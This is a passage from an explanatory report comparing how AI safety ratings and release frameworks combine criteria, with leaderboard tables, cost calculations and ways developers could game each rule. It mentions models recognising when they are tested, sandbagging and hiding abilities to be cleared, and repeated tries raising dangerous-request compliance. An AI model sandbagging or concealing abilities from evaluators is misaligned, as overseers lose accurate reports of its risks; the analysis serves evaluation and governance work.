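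*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes eight experiments on 37 open models and concludes that a model's awareness that it is being tested takes several forms. If a model recognises one kind of test but not another, a company could limit the shared error by varying the kinds of test it uses.

Weak elicitation can also affect every test if the same staff run them all in the same way. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, gave 15 downloadable models 735 dangerous requests taken from real conversations. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), reports that the models complied in about 15 per cent of runs. When Arena tried each request five times, the models complied at least once with 28.8 per cent of requests. A tester who tried each request once would miss nearly half of those.

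If every run had an independent 15 per cent chance of success, at least one of five attempts would have succeeded for 56 per cent of requests (1 − 0.85⁵). The actual figure is lower partly because some models are much stricter than others. But even for the most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the success rate rose only from 44.2 per cent with one run to 68.3 per cent with five, whereas independent runs would have given 95 per cent. The model probably refuses some requests and accepts others almost every time, so five runs provide much less information than five independent tests.

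None of these studies estimates what share of dangerous models would escape every test, so one in ten is only an illustration. But they show that no company can safely assume the share is zero.

### What a weighted average assumes

Many published ratings use a weighted average instead of counting flags. Decision theorists call this the additive value model:

overall score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

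Each v is a score on one criterion, usually from 0 to 100, and each w is that criterion's weight. The weights add up to 1.

A weighted average treats an improvement on one criterion as worth the same whatever the scores on the others. This is often wrong for AI risk. Better monitoring, for example, matters a great deal for a model that can break into corporate networks and very little for one that can't write a working program.

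This assumption doesn't require the scores to be statistically independent, but scores that rise and fall together may measure nearly the same thing. If the EU gave equal weight to training compute, model size, quantity of data and a test of hacking ability, three-quarters of the weight would go to the size of the training run.

A weight is an exchange rate between criteria, though people often read it as a statement of how important a criterion is. If security has a weight of 0.4 and refusals 0.2, one extra point for security makes up for two lost points for refusals. The rate also depends on the scale. Suppose refusals have a weight of 0.5 and a model improves from refusing 90 per cent of harmful requests to refusing all of them. On a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, the overall score rises by 5 points. If the assessors rescale it so that the weakest model, at 90 per cent, gets 0, the same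 improvement adds 50 points. Shanghai AI Laboratory rescales its tests this way, so the effective weights change whenever a new model is the best or worst in the study.

The greatest danger is that good scores hide a bad one. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists six models' results on five safety tests, of which these are four:

| Model | HarmBench | Lowest score on the other four tests | Average of all five |
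|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

HarmBench tests whether models refuse harmful requests, including ones about cybercrime and chemical or biological harm. Grok-4 scored only 0.40 on HarmBench but still averaged 0.84 across all the tests. A model that scored zero on HarmBench and perfectly on everything else would average 0.80. A gate requiring at least 0.60 on each test would have stopped both Grok-4 and R1.

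HarmBench scores on this leaderboard may also make models look safer than they are. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, the leaderboard sends models each harmful request directly, whereas the original test disguises the requests with 16 attack methods.

### Whether other weights would change the rankings

SaferAI, which built the nine cyber risk models, has also rated the safety frameworks of twelve companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored each one on 65 criteria, which they grouped into four dimensions with equal weights. The top five were:

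| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |

Anthropic's first place depends on the weight given to governance, which is 25 per cent. If that weight fell below about 19 per cent and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would lead. OpenAI's governance score is also uncertain. Elsewhere in their report, Stelling and colleagues give it as 39 per cent, which would make the two companies tie.

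These two companies' lead over the rest is much more robust. They stay in the top two unless a single dimension gets more than three-quarters of the total weight. G42, in third place, would fall behind Meta if governance counted for less than 14 per cent. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is another reason to treat third place cautiously.

The choice of criteria can matter more than the weights. Stelling and colleagues assessed only what each company promises in its framework, and Meta scored one point above Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. No reweighting of SaferAI's four dimensions could produce such a large gap in Google DeepMind's favour. SaferAI's ratings for Anthropic are out of date because they cover its policy before version 3.0.

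The weighted average hides low scores here as well. OpenAI scored 33 per cent overall, with 90 per cent for its safety advisory group and zero for internal audit. If SaferAI had instead required at least 50 per cent on every dimension, all twelve companies would have failed.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published a Safety Index for AI models on 1 December 2026. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the index combines five tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. It averages the two rates, giving more weight to refusals of harmful requests. Including harmless requests is sensible, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first.

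The weight affects which of two models ranks higher only when one refuses more harmful requests and the other answers more harmless ones. One of the five tests is a version of FORTRESS, on which several older models showed this trade-off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 out of 100 for risk and more than 21 for over-refusal, while OpenAI's o1 scored 22 and 5. (Lower is better on both.) Subtracting each score from 100 and averaging the results with equal weights puts o1 ahead by about four points. Claude leads by about three if safety has four-fifths of the weight, and the order changes when safety has a little over two-thirds of it.

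Rankings are less sensitive to the weights when models differ more. DeepSeek R1 had a risk score of 78 and almost never refused a harmless request, and it ranks last of the three whenever safety has more than about a quarter of the weight. The Safety Index gives safety more than half, so its weighting can change the order of models with close scores but would not move a model like R1 out of last place. Scale AI avoids the problem on its own FORTRESS leaderboard by ranking models on risk alone and showing over-refusal beside it.

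No calculation can determine which weights are right, and publishers change them. Artificial Analysis (2026) cut the weights of three tests from 25 per cent to 15 or 10 in version 2 of its Decision Index, a separate rating of how well models make decisions. A publisher could help readers by stating how much each weight would have to change to alter the order of the leading models.

The Safety Index also leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right response depends more on judgement or context. Leaving out a criterion gives it a weight of zero, so a model that manipulates people can still get a high score.

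### Choosing a rule by the cost of its mistakes

Böttcher and colleagues find that an all-of rule suits rare diseases and an any-of rule common ones. If only 2 per cent of AI models were dangerous, 94 per cent of the alarms from the any-of rule would be false, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the all-of rule. But this comparison treats all errors alike. A missed bioweapons capability and an unnecessary set of safeguards are very different mistakes, so a company also needs to consider what each would cost:

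expected cost per model = share dangerous × share of those missed × cost of a miss + share safe × share of those flagged × cost of a false alarm

Take the earlier example in which unnecessary safeguards cost £10 million and a missed danger costs £1 billion, and suppose that one model in five is dangerous:

| Rule | Expected cost per model, independent errors | Expected cost per model, shared error |
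|---|---|---|
| All four | £118 million | £88 million |
| Two of four | £5.9 million | £21.3 million |
| Any | £3.1 million | £22.8 million |

With independent errors, the any-of rule performs best, and it beats two-of-four as long as a miss is at least 46 times as bad as a false alarm. With the shared error, a miss would have to be at least 266 times as bad, because the any-of rule still raises all its extra false alarms but catches hardly any more dangerous models than two-of-four.

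In the last column, £20 million of every figure comes from the hidden models, and no rule can reduce it. Finding half of the hidden models would save the company about £10 million per model assessed, far more than switching between the two cheaper rules would.

A safety margin changes the errors of each measure before the company combines them. Suppose the company lowers all four thresholds, so that each measure catches 90 per cent of dangerous models instead of 80 but flags 20 per cent of safe ones instead of 10. If the errors are independent, the all-of rule now catches 66 per cent of dangerous models instead of 41, and flags only 0.16 per cent of safe ones. The any-of rule already caught almost all dangerous models, so its catch rate rises by less than 0.2 percentage points, while the share of safe models it flags rises from 34 to 59 per cent. Companies that require several measures to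 agree before they act should therefore keep wider margins than companies that act on any single measure, although even a wide margin does little against sandbagging.

### How developers can game each rule

Under an all-of rule, which requires extra safeguards only when every criterion is met, a developer can avoid them by keeping a single criterion from being met. It could run one test with poor instructions, or define one criterion so narrowly that no model meets it. OpenAI requires a risk to be measurable before tracking it in full. A less scrupulous company with the same requirement could avoid full tracking by never building a good test.

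An any-of rule is harder to game because the developer has to defeat every measure. The developer's easiest option is to change the rule by dropping a measure or raising a threshold. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds and that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the cyber ones. The final version, published in August, had no such thresholds. Outsiders had no way to tell whether xAI removed them to suit the model.

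With a gate, a developer needs to influence only one score to change the result, such as capability gain on the jailbreak scale. Multiplying scores has a similar weakness, since a very low estimate of likelihood can cancel out an enormous harm. Where compute is the first filter, a developer can avoid the filter by training a model just below the threshold or by using a larger model's answers to train a smaller one.

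Averaging encourages developers to improve whatever is easiest to improve. Under SaferAI's method, a company can raise its score by writing a more detailed framework, because the ratings measure whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well with capability thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model in time. They give less credit for vague promises such as "we may consider". This helps offset the incentive to promise little under California's SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework.

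Developers can also train models on public test questions, which would corrupt the inputs to every rule. Artificial Analysis has responded by basing 45 per cent of its Decision Index on private data, up from 25 per cent. The security company Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and reports each hazard separately. Private questions make it harder to train for a test, but they do not stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

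Overall judgement has no formula to exploit, so a developer would have to influence the people judging, by choosing who sits on the panel or which evidence they see. But people can notice things that a formula leaves out, such as a model doing suspiciously badly on one test. Judgement is therefore the only one of these rules that could detect a shared error, provided that the panel members do not work for the developer.

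### The seven schemes compared

The likely mistakes differ because each scheme relies most heavily on a different uncertain input.

| Scheme | Combining rule | Least reliable input | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-severity matrix | A fixed grid, or a product of ranks | The likelihood of events that have never happened | Giving a rare catastrophe a low priority |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Any-of for entering the class, then all-of for approval | Compute as a sign of ability, then the provider's own risk estimates | Missing a capable model trained with little compute, or accepting a risk that its provider has underestimated |
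| OpenAI's criteria for tracking risks | All-of for choosing the risks, then mostly any-of for the thresholds | Whether a risk is measurable | Leaving a severe risk without compulsory safeguards because no good test exists |
| Precautionary release decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI | Overall judgement, with safeguards unless the company can rule the ability out | Tests that a model may fail because of weak elicitation or sandbagging | Clearing a model that hid its ability, or keeping safeguards that a weaker model does not need |
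| Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework | All-of within each scenario, an average for capability, and judgement for the zone | The number of attackers and the strength of safeguards | Rating a model mainly on capability, or trusting a setting that later changes |
| Draft jailbreak severity scale | A gate, then a sum that assessors can only adjust upwards | How much the jailbreak adds to existing tools | Dismissing a serious jailbreak because an assessor scored its capability gain as zero |
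| Statistical risk models | A product of estimates, with ranges | Expert estimates that may all be wrong in the same direction | Reporting a range that is too narrow, or a total that omits new kinds of attack |
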